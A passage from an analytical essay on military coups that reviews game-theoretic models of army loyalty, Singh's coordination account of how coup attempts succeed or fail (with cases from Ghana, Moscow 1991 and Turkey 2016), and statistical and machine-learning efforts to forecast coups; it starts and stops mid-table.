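| Size of the threat | Chance of defeating it | Payoff from loyalty | Payoff from a coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.10 |

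The same army would overthrow the ruler if the threat were small but stay loyal if it were large. A ruler who knows the size of the threat can therefore always avoid a coup. She can give the army the strength it needs against the large threat, but she has to limit its strength to about 2.2 against the small one, although 3 would be better for defence.

In this model, a coup becomes possible when only the general knows how large the threat is and the ruler may misjudge it. McMahon and Slantchev think this gap in knowledge is common, because assessing enemies is part of an army's job. The ruler can keep the general loyal whether the threat is large or small by holding the army's strength at 2.2. But if the threat is large, that army has only a 35% chance of defeating it, compared with 50% for an army of strength 4. If she's fairly sure the threat is large, she'll allow a stronger army, and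 the general will use it against her if the threat is in fact small.

Syria is an awkward case for this argument because it had eight successful coups between 1950 and 1970, while its conflict with Israel remained tense. McMahon and Slantchev cite these coups to show that an enemy doesn't disappear when a government falls. That is true, but Syrian officers knew about the enemy and kept overthrowing their governments anyway. McMahon and Slantchev could answer that Syria's officers and politicians disagreed about how dangerous Israel was, but this would need evidence from the time.

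Another, simpler explanation is that officers often believe the government is the reason they are losing, as the Egyptian officers did after 1948. Whether or not they are right, a more serious threat then gives them a stronger reason for a coup. The model leaves this out, because in it the general is equally likely to defeat the enemy whether he is serving the ruler or has replaced her.

McMahon and Slantchev also criticise the commitment problem in the work of Acemoglu and colleagues. They argue that a government can't disband its army overnight, so the continuing danger of a coup should be reason enough to keep paying the soldiers well. They are partly right. The extension with a foreign enemy gives a similar result: promises are more believable when the government has to keep its army for longer. But the danger of a coup ends once the army is gone, and soldiers who expect to lose their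 jobs will plan for that.

The models disagree partly because they leave out different things. In *The Guardianship Dilemma* the ruler hands over the resources before the general decides, so the ruler doesn't need to promise anything about the future. In *A Theory of Military Dictatorships* everybody knows the relevant facts, so nobody can misjudge a threat. Real governments may have to make promises about the future and also risk misjudging threats.

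### An army that stands aside

In the models described so far, the army either obeys or takes power. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine 2022) adds a third choice, which is to stand aside while an uprising or rebellion removes the ruler. This is attractive if the army expects to survive under the next government. Egypt's generals, for example, let President Hosni Mubarak fall in 2011 and kept their own positions. The political scientist Peter Feaver has modelled a milder form of disobedience, shirking, in which officers do less than their superiors want.

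A large threat could therefore deter a coup without making the army loyal, because the army might desert instead. In the numerical example, the general facing a threat of size 4 expected 0.125 from loyalty and 0.10 from a coup, so he stayed loyal. Suppose the rebels would let him keep a post worth 0.2 if he refused to fight them. Desertion would then be worth more to him than either loyalty or a coup, so he would neither overthrow the ruler nor defend him.

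Paine concludes that a competent army will reliably defend its ruler only against a radical movement that threatens the whole elite, officers included. Officers have much less reason to fight a movement that only wants a different president. The army's loyalty can therefore depend more on what the enemy would do to it than on how strong the enemy is.

This leads to a disagreement about competent officers. McMahon and Slantchev argue that a ruler should always choose the most competent general available and control him by limiting his resources, because she has to pay for resources but not for competence. Paine argues that a competent army is more likely to survive a change of regime intact, so it has less reason to save the ruler. He therefore expects rulers to put competence first only in narrow circumstances. Which view fits a given country depends on whether its officers think the next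 government would keep them, which researchers could try to find out.

### What the models can and cannot settle

A model can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and that two claims which seem to conflict can both be true, as in the argument over whether larger military budgets prevent coups. Money spent on salaries raises *w*, while money spent on tanks may raise *p*. In the teaching version, an increase in *p* from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the pay needed to keep the army obedient by 16, so a budget that has this effect makes a coup more attractive unless it also raises *w* by at least 16. Whether larger budgets prevent coups therefore depends on what the money buys. Evidence is needed to determine how much loyalty a given pay rise buys, or how far a rival force reduces *p*.

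Models can't show which assumptions are true, and a good fit with the data may not settle it either. McMahon and Slantchev discuss statistical studies in which coups were less likely during wars and international crises. One explanation is that fighting leaves soldiers fewer opportunities to plot. Another is that a crisis rallies people behind the government and makes its promises to the army more believable. McMahon and Slantchev offer a third, that war leaves generals and ministers little room to disagree about the threat. All three predict fewer coups in wartime, so we can't tell from the pattern which is right. Testing the third would require knowing what each side believed, which McMahon and Slantchev admit is hard to measure directly.

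McMahon and Slantchev also warn that their model is "emphatically not a general model of coups", because it leaves out how plotters organise and how coups succeed. All five models share this limitation to some degree. They treat the army as a single decision-maker with a known chance of success, although that chance depends largely on what individual officers decide.

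## What reconstructions of coup attempts show: officers guessing what others will do

Most of an army learns about a coup only after it has begun. Each commander then has to decide whether to join the plotters, resist them or wait. The plotters can't settle these decisions in advance because they have to keep their group small to stay secret (Zhu Qi 2024, *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*). The outcome therefore depends on what the other commanders do in the next few hours.

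The fullest study of those hours is *Seizing Power* (2014) by Naunihal Singh, a political scientist at the US Naval War College. To find out why some coups succeed and others fail, Singh drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000.

### Battle, election or coordination

Singh rejected two older answers. One is that a coup is a small battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a review of Singh's book, traces this view to Edward Luttwak's handbook on coups, which stressed secrecy, speed and tactical skill. Singh objected that both sides in a coup belong to the same country and want to govern it, so they avoid heavy fighting, and the losers usually surrender or flee.

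Singh interviewed officers from both sides of several coups in Ghana, and most told him that their political beliefs had little to do with whom they supported. They had looked for the side likely to win, partly to protect themselves and partly because they felt responsible for their soldiers. This counts against the other answer, that a coup is like a violent election in which officers back the cause they prefer.

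Singh concluded that a coup is a coordination game. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes him defining this as a situation in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". Officers don't want to be on the losing side or to fight other units of their own army. In Democracy Paradox's interview *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh said that officers sometimes back the side that seems to be winning, even when they would prefer the other side to win, because they fear a civil war.

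### A game with two commanders

Singh used a standard game called the battle of the sexes, in which a couple disagree about where to spend the evening but would rather be together than apart. In this version, which uses invented numbers, a coup has begun and two colonels have not yet declared a side. Colonel A would like a new government and Colonel B prefers the old one. Neither knows what the other will do. Each cell shows A's payoff first, then B's.

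| | B joins the coup | B stays loyal |
|---|---|---|
| A joins the coup | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A stays loyal | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If both colonels join the coup, neither gains by changing sides alone, since that would mean fighting the other. The same is true if both stay loyal. So both outcomes are stable, and the colonels' preferences don't determine which one they reach.

Each colonel's choice depends on what he expects the other to do. Let *q* be A's estimate of the chance that B will join. Joining is worth 3*q* to A and staying loyal is worth 2(1 − *q*), so A joins if *q* is above 40%. The same calculation for B gives a threshold of 60%. So a colonel who wants the coup will oppose it if he thinks the other is unlikely to join, and one who dislikes it will join if he is fairly sure the other will.

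Between 40% and 60%, each colonel follows his own preference, and they end up fighting. But this range shrinks as the colonels' payoff from fighting gets worse. If a split is worth −10 to each colonel instead of 0, the thresholds move to 48% and 52%. Officers who are very afraid of fighting each other will give almost no weight to their own preferences, which is roughly what Singh's interviewees described.

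### Why plotters go to the radio station

A plotter who can change what both colonels expect can win without defeating either of them. Private messages would help only a little, because A might believe his but wouldn't know whether B had received one. A radio broadcast reaches both, and each knows that the other has probably heard it. Game theorists call this common knowledge, and Singh's argument relies heavily on it.

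The content of the broadcast matters as much as its reach. Officers who hear a speech about the government's crimes learn what the plotters want, but not who is winning. In WNYC Studios' *Breaking news consumers handbook military coup edition*, Singh advises plotters to announce that "we have already succeeded". The claim may be false when the plotters make it and become true because officers believe it. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook.

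A government can also influence what officers expect others to do. On 20 July 1944, German officers tried to kill Hitler and take over the state, and told other commanders that the whole army was with them. But they failed to take the radio stations. Late that afternoon the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, announced by radio that Hitler was alive, and even some of the plot's supporters then deserted it.

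### Ghana in April 1967

A junta called the National Liberation Council had governed Ghana since overthrowing President Kwame Nkrumah in February 1966. On 17 April 1967 Lieutenant Samuel Arthur drove from Ho to the capital, Accra, with about 120 men from an armoured reconnaissance unit. His soldiers attacked the seat of government and killed Lieutenant General Emmanuel Kotoka, one of the leaders of the 1966 coup. They also took the broadcasting station, and Arthur announced that the junta no longer existed.

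A force of 120 men could not have defeated the Ghanaian army, but Singh thought the attempt came close to succeeding because Arthur's control of the radio created a "fog of coup" in which senior officers did not know how many units were behind him and held back from opposing him. The attempt ended when middle-ranking officers loyal to the government confronted and arrested the plotters. A firing squad executed Arthur and another lieutenant, Moses Yeboah, in May.

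The political scientist Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, thinks this case counts against Singh because loyalty mattered more than messaging. She has a point about how the attempt ended, since the broadcast can explain why the generals hesitated but not why lower-ranking officers didn't. Singh's theory could still explain the arrests if those officers had learned how few men Arthur had, but showing this would require evidence of what they knew at the time.

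Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings led two later attempts in Ghana against the same government. The first, on 15 May 1979, failed, and he went on trial. On 4 June soldiers freed him, he went on the radio, and by the end of the day the government had fallen after heavy fighting. Ordinary soldiers' grievances can hardly have changed much in three weeks. One plausible explanation for the different outcome is that the trial made Rawlings's complaints public, so each soldier who shared them learned that many others did too, although the rebels also had to win the fighting.

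### Why generals succeed more often

Singh divided coup attempts by the rank of their leaders. Generals usually lead attempts from the top. Majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels, who command the fighting units, lead those from the middle. Captains, junior officers and enlisted soldiers lead those from the bottom. Singh found that the chance of success rises with the leaders' rank.

*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) found a similar pattern in 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. "Elite officers", who already belonged to the political leadership, succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts, compared with 29% for "combat officers", who didn't belong to it.

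This is some of the best evidence against the battle view. If the troops under a plotter's direct command decided the outcome, colonels should do best. Generals have other advantages. They can call a meeting of commanders and send orders down the normal chain of command, and most officers have little reason to doubt a general who says that the army has taken power.

Rank alone may matter less than connections. Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel when he pushed aside General Naguib in Egypt in 1954, but he sat on the ruling council, so Albrecht and colleagues count him as an elite officer. According to another dataset, forty of the coups they attribute to elite officers had no general among the plotters.

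The gap between 76.4% and 29% probably overstates how much a senior position helps. Senior officers have more to lose and better information, so they may wait for better odds. Generals can also order colonels' units into action, which gives them more force as well as more credibility.

Singh also found that a country's history of coups affects the outcome of new ones, which he attributes to officers' expectations. If the last coup succeeded, officers expect the next one to succeed without a civil war, so they join it. The Strategy Bridge's review doubts this, because officers could easily blame an earlier failure on incompetent plotters and judge a respected new leader on his own merits. That seems right for individual cases, but past results could still influence officers who know little about the new leader.

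### Moscow in August 1991

The failed Soviet coup is a hard test for both the battle view and the finding about rank. Its leaders included Defence Minister Dmitry Yazov, KGB head Vladimir Kryuchkov and Interior Minister Boris Pugo. Together they controlled nearly all the armed force in the country.

On 18 August 1991 the plotters cut off the telephones at President Mikhail Gorbachev's holiday home in Crimea. Their envoys then asked him to declare a state of emergency or hand over his powers, and he refused. The next morning state radio and television announced that Gorbachev was ill, that Vice-President Gennady Yanayev had taken over and that an emergency committee was governing the country. Tanks entered Moscow.

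So far the plotters had done much of what Singh would recommend. But they had not arrested Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, then the largest Soviet republic. He drove to the Russian parliament building, climbed onto a tank outside it and called the committee's actions a coup. That evening the state television news showed him speaking from the tank, and also showed a press conference at which Yanayev's hands trembled. Anyone in the army trying to guess which side would win now had a reason to doubt the committee, and knew that millions of others had seen the same pictures.

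A few tank crews went over to Yeltsin, and his supporters exaggerated how many others were following. According to Orbach's summary of Singh's account, they persuaded the public and the army that the committee consisted of feeble old men whose troops were deserting. The committee planned to storm the parliament in the early hours of 21 August, but by then its members were almost sure that their troops would disobey, and they cancelled the attack. Yazov withdrew the army from Moscow that day.

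The plotters had far more force than Yeltsin and lost without using most of it, which is very hard to explain if a coup is a battle. Uncertainty about who would win was one thing holding the soldiers back. Another was the tens of thousands of civilians around the parliament, many of whom the troops would have had to kill to take it. Soviet soldiers had killed civilians in Tbilisi in 1989 and in Vilnius in January 1991, and many officers felt that politicians had left the army to take the blame. An officer who remembered this might have refused to attack even if he had been sure the committee would win.

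The crowd also complicates Singh's claim that street protests are unlikely to stop a coup. He accepts that civilians matter when they strongly influence officers. In Moscow they did so because their presence meant an attack would do far more harm, and every commander who might receive the order could see this.

### Geddes on keeping the army together

The outcome of the two-colonel game depends on how much officers dislike a split. In a 1999 paper, *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, the American political scientist Barbara Geddes argued that most professional officers care more about the survival and effectiveness of the armed forces than about anything else, including holding office. Some would like to govern and some would prefer to stay in barracks, but nearly all would accept either rather than see the army divide.

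Geddes used this to explain how military governments end as well as how they begin. When officers in power disagree seriously about policy or who should lead, returning to barracks can reunite them and lets them keep their careers. Members of a ruling party have no military career to return to, so they have more reason to stay in power. This fits the finding that military regimes are short-lived and often negotiate their exit.

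Officers' guesses about what others will do may also explain why so many coups end with few deaths. An officer who sees the other side gaining can change sides or give up, and the army stays in one piece. But officers sometimes guess wrongly. In Spain in July 1936, part of the army rose against the Republic and part stayed loyal. Neither side gave way, and a civil war followed.

Geddes's argument applies better to career officers than to the ranks below them. After Rawlings took power in 1979, his government had eight senior officers shot, including three former heads of state. The soldiers who supported the executions were attacking the hierarchy that Geddes expected officers to protect.

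### Doubts about the evidence

Singh acknowledges that interviews are weak evidence of why people acted as they did. Some plotters convinced him that they had acted because an elected leader had become less democratic, but he then discovered that they had begun plotting years earlier. Even after interviewing people for around six hours each and talking to others who knew them, he felt unable to determine their motives.

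The same doubt applies to officers who say they chose the likely winner to avoid bloodshed, because that is a more flattering reason for changing sides than fear or ambition. The officers most willing to fight for a cause are also more likely to have died for it, as Arthur and Yeboah did, so they are missing from the interviews. Singh's claim would be stronger if records from the time showed officers changing sides soon after a broadcast, before they could have known the result.

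His choice of cases is also narrow, since seven of the eight he studied in depth come from Ghana. Orbach suspects that some of the conclusions reflect African conditions. Rabinowitz doubts that one of the seven, General Acheampong's self-coup of 1975, belongs in a study of coups.

Orbach's main objection is that Singh dismisses ideology too quickly. In July 1944 both the plotters and their opponents assumed that German soldiers would not follow a coup while Hitler lived. In Tokyo in 1936, some undecided officers leaned towards the rebels until the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt. Once officers knew what he wanted, even those who sympathised with the rebels could no longer support them.

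These cases call for a change to Singh's theory but don't refute it. An officer's own beliefs may matter much less than what he thinks other officers believe. The emperor's order worked as a signal because every officer knew how the army regarded him and so expected the others to obey. A lieutenant's broadcast had no such backing. Finer's idea of legitimacy therefore still matters, because legitimacy helps determine whose announcement officers expect others to follow.

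Turkey's failed coup of July 2016 raises a different problem. The plotters seized the state broadcaster and announced that they had taken power, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan spoke to the country by video call on another channel, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach concludes that plotters can no longer monopolise information in a modern country. (In December 2025 soldiers in Benin announced on state television that they had removed the president, and they too had failed by the end of the day.)

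Yet the Turkish plotters had other weaknesses. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Turkey has had lots coups heres why one failed* notes that they failed to arrest Erdoğan or his prime minister. They also took the chief of staff, Hulusi Akar, hostage but failed to win him over. The Nation's *Why Turkey's Coup Failed* reports that most of the army opposed them and that other generals fought back. A broadcast can't easily persuade officers that the army is united when its commander is missing and the president is on television.

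The theory can explain almost any result if we judge the broadcasts only after we know the outcome. Singh says that Hugo Chávez's 1992 attempt in Venezuela failed, despite wide support, because the plotters' message was garbled. That may be true, but any broadcast from a failed coup looks unconvincing in retrospect. A fair test would be to have people who don't know the outcomes rate the broadcasts, and then check whether successful coups had the higher-rated ones.

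Even if the theory passed that test, it would do more to explain who wins than who tries. It describes what officers do once a coup has started, but the first plotters need a reason to take the risk. Combat officers made 36 of the 54 attempts between 2000 and 2017, although earlier attempts by such officers had usually failed. Their grievances and ambitions may explain this, or they may have misjudged their chances, but we can't determine which from the coordination game.

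### Obedience without loyalty

Coups are hard to predict partly because officers can obey a government that none of them wants. Suppose the numbers in the game are different and both colonels want a new government. Each gets 3 if both join, 2 if both stay loyal and −10 if they split. With these numbers, each will join only if he thinks the other is at least 48% likely to do so. If both put the chance at 30%, both will stay loyal, and they could go on doing so for years.

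An outside observer watching these colonels could not tell them from two loyal ones. A long record of obedience is therefore weak evidence of loyalty when officers have no safe way to learn each other's views. Asking each officer privately what he thinks of the government wouldn't be enough either, because his decision to join a coup also depends on what he expects the others to do.

Such obedience can end quickly. If both colonels see an event that raises each one's estimate from 30% to 60%, both will join the coup within hours, although neither has changed his mind about the government. Singh gives the example of a ruler's failing health. When everybody can see it, as in Robert Mugabe's last years in power in Zimbabwe, officers start planning for what comes next and know that others are doing the same.

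The same mechanism can protect a government that officers dislike, if each expects the others to defend it. Rulers can also make coordination harder by setting up rival forces outside the regular chain of command. To predict a coup, it would help to know which officers can speak to each other in confidence and whose word the rest would believe. A government's own intelligence service may struggle to find this out, and outsiders seldom can.

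## What cross-national statistics predict, and how well

Statistical studies test how well facts such as a country's income, its form of government and the date of its last coup distinguish years with coups from years without. Anyone can look up these facts, whereas officers hide what they think of a government. Because the studies include years without coups, they avoid a weakness of Finer's evidence, which came mostly from armies that had intervened.

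### How the studies work

A typical study uses a table with one row for each country in each year or month. One column shows whether a coup attempt took place, as a 1 or a 0, and the others contain possible causes. The researcher then fits an equation that turns the causes into a probability. The usual choice, logistic regression, has the form

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *p* is the chance of a coup in that row, each *x* is a possible cause, and each *b* measures how strongly that cause is associated with coups. The fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of a coup. When a cause rises by one unit, the odds are multiplied by *e*ᵇ. If *b* is 0.7, for example, the odds roughly double, and a risk of 4% becomes about 7.7%.

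Leaders rarely lose power outside the normal rules. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014), which forecast such events, used monthly data for up to 168 countries from March 2001 to March 2014. The data included 45 events, or about two in every thousand country-months. A model that always predicted "no event" would have been right more than 99% of the time but useless, so the share of correct predictions is a poor measure of how good a model is.

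The equation also can't show what causes what. If poor countries have more coups, poverty may lead to coups, coups may lead to poverty, or a weak state may produce both.

### Poverty and slow growth

Londregan and Poole (1990), in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, tried to deal with this by jointly estimating the effects of income on coups and of coups on income. Using data on 121 countries from 1950 to 1982, they found that poverty made a government much more likely to fall to a coup, but found little evidence that coups slowed income growth. The Globalist cites an unnamed "classic study" of the coup trap, probably this one, as finding that each doubling of income per head cut the probability of a successful coup by 40% to 70%, depending on the region.

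In *Coup Traps*, a preliminary draft, the economists Collier and Hoeffler (2005) found a smaller effect in Africa. They analysed together 145 plots that went no further, 109 failed attempts and 82 successful coups, most of them after 1960. The average country in their data had a 10.4% chance of a plot each year. Doubling its income would have reduced that to about 9%, and raising its growth rate by four percentage points to about 9.6%. Low income also made it more likely that a plot would lead to an attempt and that an attempt would succeed, which they thought was a sign of weak states.

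These results depend on how they divided the data by time. They split each year into five periods of 73 days so that several plots in one year could count separately. When they used whole years instead, neither income nor growth was statistically significant. They attributed this to lost information, and using whole years did lose some events. But their income figures are annual, so splitting the year repeats each figure five times, which can make an estimate look more certain than it is.

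Some of the coup risk attributed to poverty may also come from conditions that accompany it. *Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk* (Belkin and Schofer, 2003) fitted a close copy of Londregan and Poole's model to data from 1960 to 2000. The coefficients imply that doubling a country's income cut the odds of a coup attempt by about 25%. Adding a measure of the strength of the country's institutions and its recent coups reduced that figure to about 15%.

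The broadest test is *When to Expect a Coup D'État* (Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt, 2016), which took 66 proposed causes from 42 earlier studies and tested them on monthly data covering 164 countries and 465 coup attempts from 1952 to 2011. Researchers can often get the result they expect by choosing which other variables to include, so the paper used extreme bounds analysis, which repeats the test with many combinations of variables. Every model included seven standard variables, among them income, growth, democracy and past coups. The researchers added the other 59 in every combination of up to three, and ran more than three million regressions in all. They called a variable robust if at least 90% of the distribution of its estimated effects lay on the same side of zero.

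Slow growth passed this test, but income did not. The average estimate implies that growth four percentage points lower adds about 0.7 percentage points to a yearly coup risk of roughly 4%. In the models that compared countries within the same region, income was statistically significant in only 22% and democracy in 1%.

Gassebner and colleagues warn that failing such a strict test doesn't make a variable irrelevant. Income could fail because other variables in the model account for its effect. For example, if poverty leads to government crises and the crises lead to coups, a model that includes crises will show little separate effect of poverty. Poverty may therefore still make coups more likely, even though the evidence for slow growth is more consistent.

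No characteristic of the armed forces passed the test either. This fits Finer's observation that almost every modern army is stronger than its government. The result may also arise because rulers keep the armies they distrust small. Small armies would then include some of the most dangerous ones, and size would look unimportant.

### The coup trap

Even after allowing for the link between coups and low income, Londregan and Poole found that a coup made further coups more likely, a pattern known as the coup trap. In Collier and Hoeffler's data, doubling the time since the last plot cut the risk of another by 63%. This was by far their largest effect, and it remained significant when they used whole years.

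Collier and Hoeffler attribute the trap to weak legitimacy. Rulers who took power by force can't easily argue that doing so is wrong, and they haven't ruled long enough for people to accept them out of habit. Belkin and Schofer add that coups weaken the courts and legislatures that might restrain the next plotters. Singh's work suggests that coups also recur because officers who have just seen one succeed expect the next one to succeed.

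But the same pattern could appear even if no coup ever caused another. Suppose again that half of all countries have an 8% risk every year and the other half have none. Any country that had a coup last year must be in the first half, so its risk this year is 8%, twice the average of 4%. A researcher who couldn't tell the two groups apart might conclude that last year's coup had doubled the risk.

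One way to separate the explanations is to compare each country only with itself at other times, as Gassebner and colleagues did. This removes the effect of fixed differences between countries. Having had a coup before was one of the most robust predictors in the study when they compared countries within a region, but it was no longer robust when they compared each country with itself. They think this is because the variable hardly changes over time, since it switches from "never" to "at least once" and stays there. The time since the last coup was still significant in most of the within-country models when they tested its three terms together.

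The risk of another coup seems unusually high in the years just after one. But part of the difference in risk between countries with and without a history of coups probably comes from weaknesses that existed before the first coup.

### Structural risk and triggers

France's last successful coup was in 1958 and Syria's was in 1970, both more than thirty years before Belkin and Schofer wrote. A measure that counts only recent coups would therefore give the two countries the same score. Specialists would still have considered Syria much more at risk, because its rulers prevented coups by using patronage, filling the army with loyalists and setting armed forces against each other. If they had stopped, conspiracies would probably have resumed.

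Belkin and Schofer therefore distinguished structural causes, which make a coup possible and usually change slowly, from triggers, which are short-term crises that help determine its timing. They compare structural causes to high cholesterol and triggers to the stressful event that brings on a heart attack. Of 21 causes proposed in earlier work, they classed nine as purely structural. They kept the three that had a convincing theory behind them, good statistical support and data for every country:

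- the strength of civil society, for which they used the number of memberships held in international non-governmental organisations;
- the legitimacy of the regime, which they judged by how openly and regularly political groups could compete;
- whether a successful coup had taken place in the past ten years.

They put these on a common scale and added them up to get a risk score for 167 states between 1960 and 2000. The lowest-scoring quarter of country-years had 7 coups and coup attempts, or one per 195 country-years, while the highest-scoring quarter had 198, or one per seven. With income, region and the number of recent coups held constant, a country that scored one standard deviation higher had about twice the odds of a coup.

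The gap between the top and bottom quarters somewhat overstates how well the index predicts coups, because Belkin and Schofer chose its three components partly for their correlation with coups. Better evidence for the index is that, between 1966 and 1986, governments of countries with high scores were more likely to divide their armed forces into rival organisations, which suggests that the index measures a danger those governments recognised.

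The index would probably have missed the 1973 coup in Chile, because the country had strong unions, competitive parties and no recent successful coup. Belkin and Schofer argue that triggers can't lead to a coup without structural causes. Chile seems to contradict this, unless its institutions had already lost their legitimacy in a way the index would not record.

Triggers are harder to study because the order of events matters. Government crises and purges both passed Gassebner and colleagues' test, but the data on them are yearly. A crisis in the same year as a coup may have caused the coup or resulted from it, and a ruler who survives an attempt often purges the officers he suspects. Belkin and Schofer note the same problem with protests, because the available data sometimes include only the year of an event.

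### Whether grievance has been ruled out

Collier and Hoeffler found that neither income inequality nor political repression had a significant effect on the risk of a plot, and concluded that the standard indicators of grievance don't explain coups. Their result isn't evidence that officers' grievances are unimportant.

Inequality statistics measure how a country's income is shared, not whether captains are waiting too long for promotion or blame the president for a lost war. Collier and Hoeffler's own theory gives little reason to expect inequality to affect the risk of a coup. The groups a government excludes are unlikely to have many members in its army, so those groups' resentment should lead to rebellion rather than a coup. Officers are more likely to act on a national concern or their own conditions of service.

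To test those conditions, Collier and Hoeffler used military spending divided by the number of soldiers, since they had no figures for pay. It had no significant effect. They admit that this is a poor substitute, because a government that buys aircraft will seem to pay its soldiers well. It was also available for only 775 of their 6,970 observations. (Powell later tested the same measure on data from many more countries.)

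Governments may also raise pay because they fear a coup, which would hide any benefit of higher pay. Collier and Hoeffler tried to correct for this by predicting spending per soldier from things that should have no direct effect on plots, including how long the military had previously ruled. But past military rule may well affect the risk of a plot directly, so this didn't solve the problem. They used a similar method for total military spending and found that higher spending went with more plots. They found no effect without the correction, and they had not yet adjusted the margin of error to account for using predicted figures, so the result is only weak evidence that military spending raises the risk of a plot.

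Other measures of repression give a different result. Collier and Hoeffler scored how democratic a country's institutions were. Gassebner and colleagues used a scale of political terror, meaning state violence against citizens, and found that more terror was robustly associated with more coups. But this correlation doesn't show what officers resented. They may have disliked carrying out the repression, or the government may have become more violent because it already feared them.

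Belkin and Schofer left out officers' grievances because nobody could measure them across many countries. They also pointed out that all armies have grievances. Merely having grievances therefore can't explain why only some armies rebel, although differences in how strongly officers feel them might.

The most direct evidence comes from studies with other limitations. The comparison of 229 coups between 1946 and 1970 coded the plotters' corporate grievances but had no information on armies that stayed loyal. The finding that coups are more likely in the years after a mutiny rests on data that include quiet years. But a mutiny is a sign both that soldiers are openly unhappy and that discipline has broken down, so the finding can't show which of the two matters. A proper test would need regular surveys of officers in many countries, including those without coups, and few governments would allow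 them.

### Why most alarms are false

A model can find most coups and still give mostly false alarms. Suppose it gives an alarm in 80% of the years that have a coup and in 10% of the years that don't. If the share of years with a coup is *r*, the share of its alarms that are correct is

0.8*r* / (0.8*r* + 0.1(1 − *r*)).

The table applies this to 1,000 rows of data, using the rates given earlier for 1950–2023 and 2011–2023.

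| Type of data | Coups | Coups found | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years, at a 4% yearly risk | 40 | 32 | 96 | 25% |
| Years, at a 1.3% yearly risk | 13 | 10 | 99 | 10% |
| Months, at a 4% yearly risk | 3 | 3 | 100 | 3% |

Three in four alarms are false at the higher yearly coup rate, and nine in ten at the lower one. For half of the alarms to be correct, the model could give a false alarm in only about 3% of years without a coup at the higher rate, and 1% at the lower one. Monthly forecasts are more useful to anyone who has to act on them, but fewer coups happen in a month than in a year.

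The alarms are still informative. At the 4% rate, an alarm raises the estimated risk to 25%, and no alarm lowers it to about 1%.

Belkin and Schofer's results show that the example is realistic. The two researchers counted a model as predicting a coup whenever its estimated risk for the year was above 8%.

| Model | Coups found | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Number of recent coups | 35% | 18% |
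| Structural index | 55% | 13% |
| Londregan and Poole's model | 55% | 15% |
| Belkin and Schofer's full model | 67% | 22% |

The full model's percentages work out to 142 correct alarms and 513 false ones. It identified almost twice as many coups as simply counting recent coups did, and a slightly higher share of its alarms were correct. Belkin and Schofer don't describe testing the model on years they hadn't used to fit it, so it would probably do worse on new data.

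### Forecasting systems

CoupCast was a public project that produced monthly coup forecasts using machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in past data without the researcher specifying the equation. The political scientist Curtis Bell developed it at One Earth Future, a non-profit. Its published estimates stop in August 2021. The project moved to the University of Central Florida that December, and Jonathan Powell, who took over as director, planned to relaunch it in spring 2025.

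The project's own history doesn't report how accurate its forecasts were, so it doesn't show how well machine learning works. One Earth Future's executive director came to doubt that the predictions could have much effect on policy. *Predicting Regime Change*, an article about the project, reports that CoupCast had only 600 positive examples to learn from. This is very few for a method that looks for combinations of causes. Twenty yes-or-no factors can combine in more than a million ways, and 600 coups can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

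Forecasts for single countries are therefore usually low. In Good Authority's *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017*, the political scientists Andreas Beger and Michael Ward gave Burundi the world's highest risk of a coup attempt, at 12%, and Turkey 10%. A year without an attempt in Burundi would not prove the forecast wrong. Testing such forecasts requires collecting many of them and checking whether about one in ten of the countries given a 10% risk has an attempt.

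Human forecasters face the same difficulty. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be a successful coup d’état in Africa*, 95 people estimated the chance of a successful coup anywhere on the continent within six months. Their final combined forecast was 28% before soldiers took power in Madagascar in October 2025. The forecast may have been reasonable, since events with a 28% chance happen more than a quarter of the time.

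Newer work looks more closely at how causes combine. *Political Fragility*, a study for the International Monetary Fund by Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues (2024), uses machine learning to examine how short-term stresses interact with lasting weaknesses. A recession, for example, might matter much more in a country whose institutions are already weak. Their follow-up, *State Fragility* (2025), derives a coup probability for every country and concludes that better policies and stronger institutions have larger benefits in chronically fragile states.

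LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup*, a student project that deserves less weight, covered 150 countries from 1980 to 2024. The military's influence in government was by far the strongest predictor, while economic conditions were weak ones. That influence is useful for forecasting coups but explains less than it seems to, because an army that already controls much of the government has gone part of the way to a coup. The students' models completely failed to predict the 2021 attack on the United States Capitol, though only wider definitions of a coup include it.

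*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) brings the statistics closer to Singh's account by fitting a model of coordination to about 11,000 country-years from 1950 to 2021. The data show when coups were attempted and which succeeded, but the officers' expectations of each other have to be inferred using the model.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how people respond to it. A foreign ministry loses very little by reading more reports from the country, but a ruler who dismisses officers may give loyal ones a reason to plot, as Obote did when he tried to remove Amin from his command.

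## What coup-proofing does, from cases and from data

A ruler who fears a coup can try to make officers less willing to attempt one or less able to succeed. Political scientists call such measures coup-proofing. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) examines how the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria used them. Between March 1949 and the end of 1980, plotters attempted 55 coups in Arab states, and about half succeeded. Quinlivan counts 15 successful coups in Syria alone between 1949 and 1970, which is more than some other counts. Hafez al-Asad took power there in November 1970 and was still president when Quinlivan wrote. Saddam Hussein had ruled Iraq since 1979, although many observers had expected his officers to remove him after his defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

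### Five measures in three countries

Quinlivan found the same five measures in all three countries. He didn't sort them into disposition, opportunity and capability, but most of them fit.

| Measure | Example | What it mainly changes |
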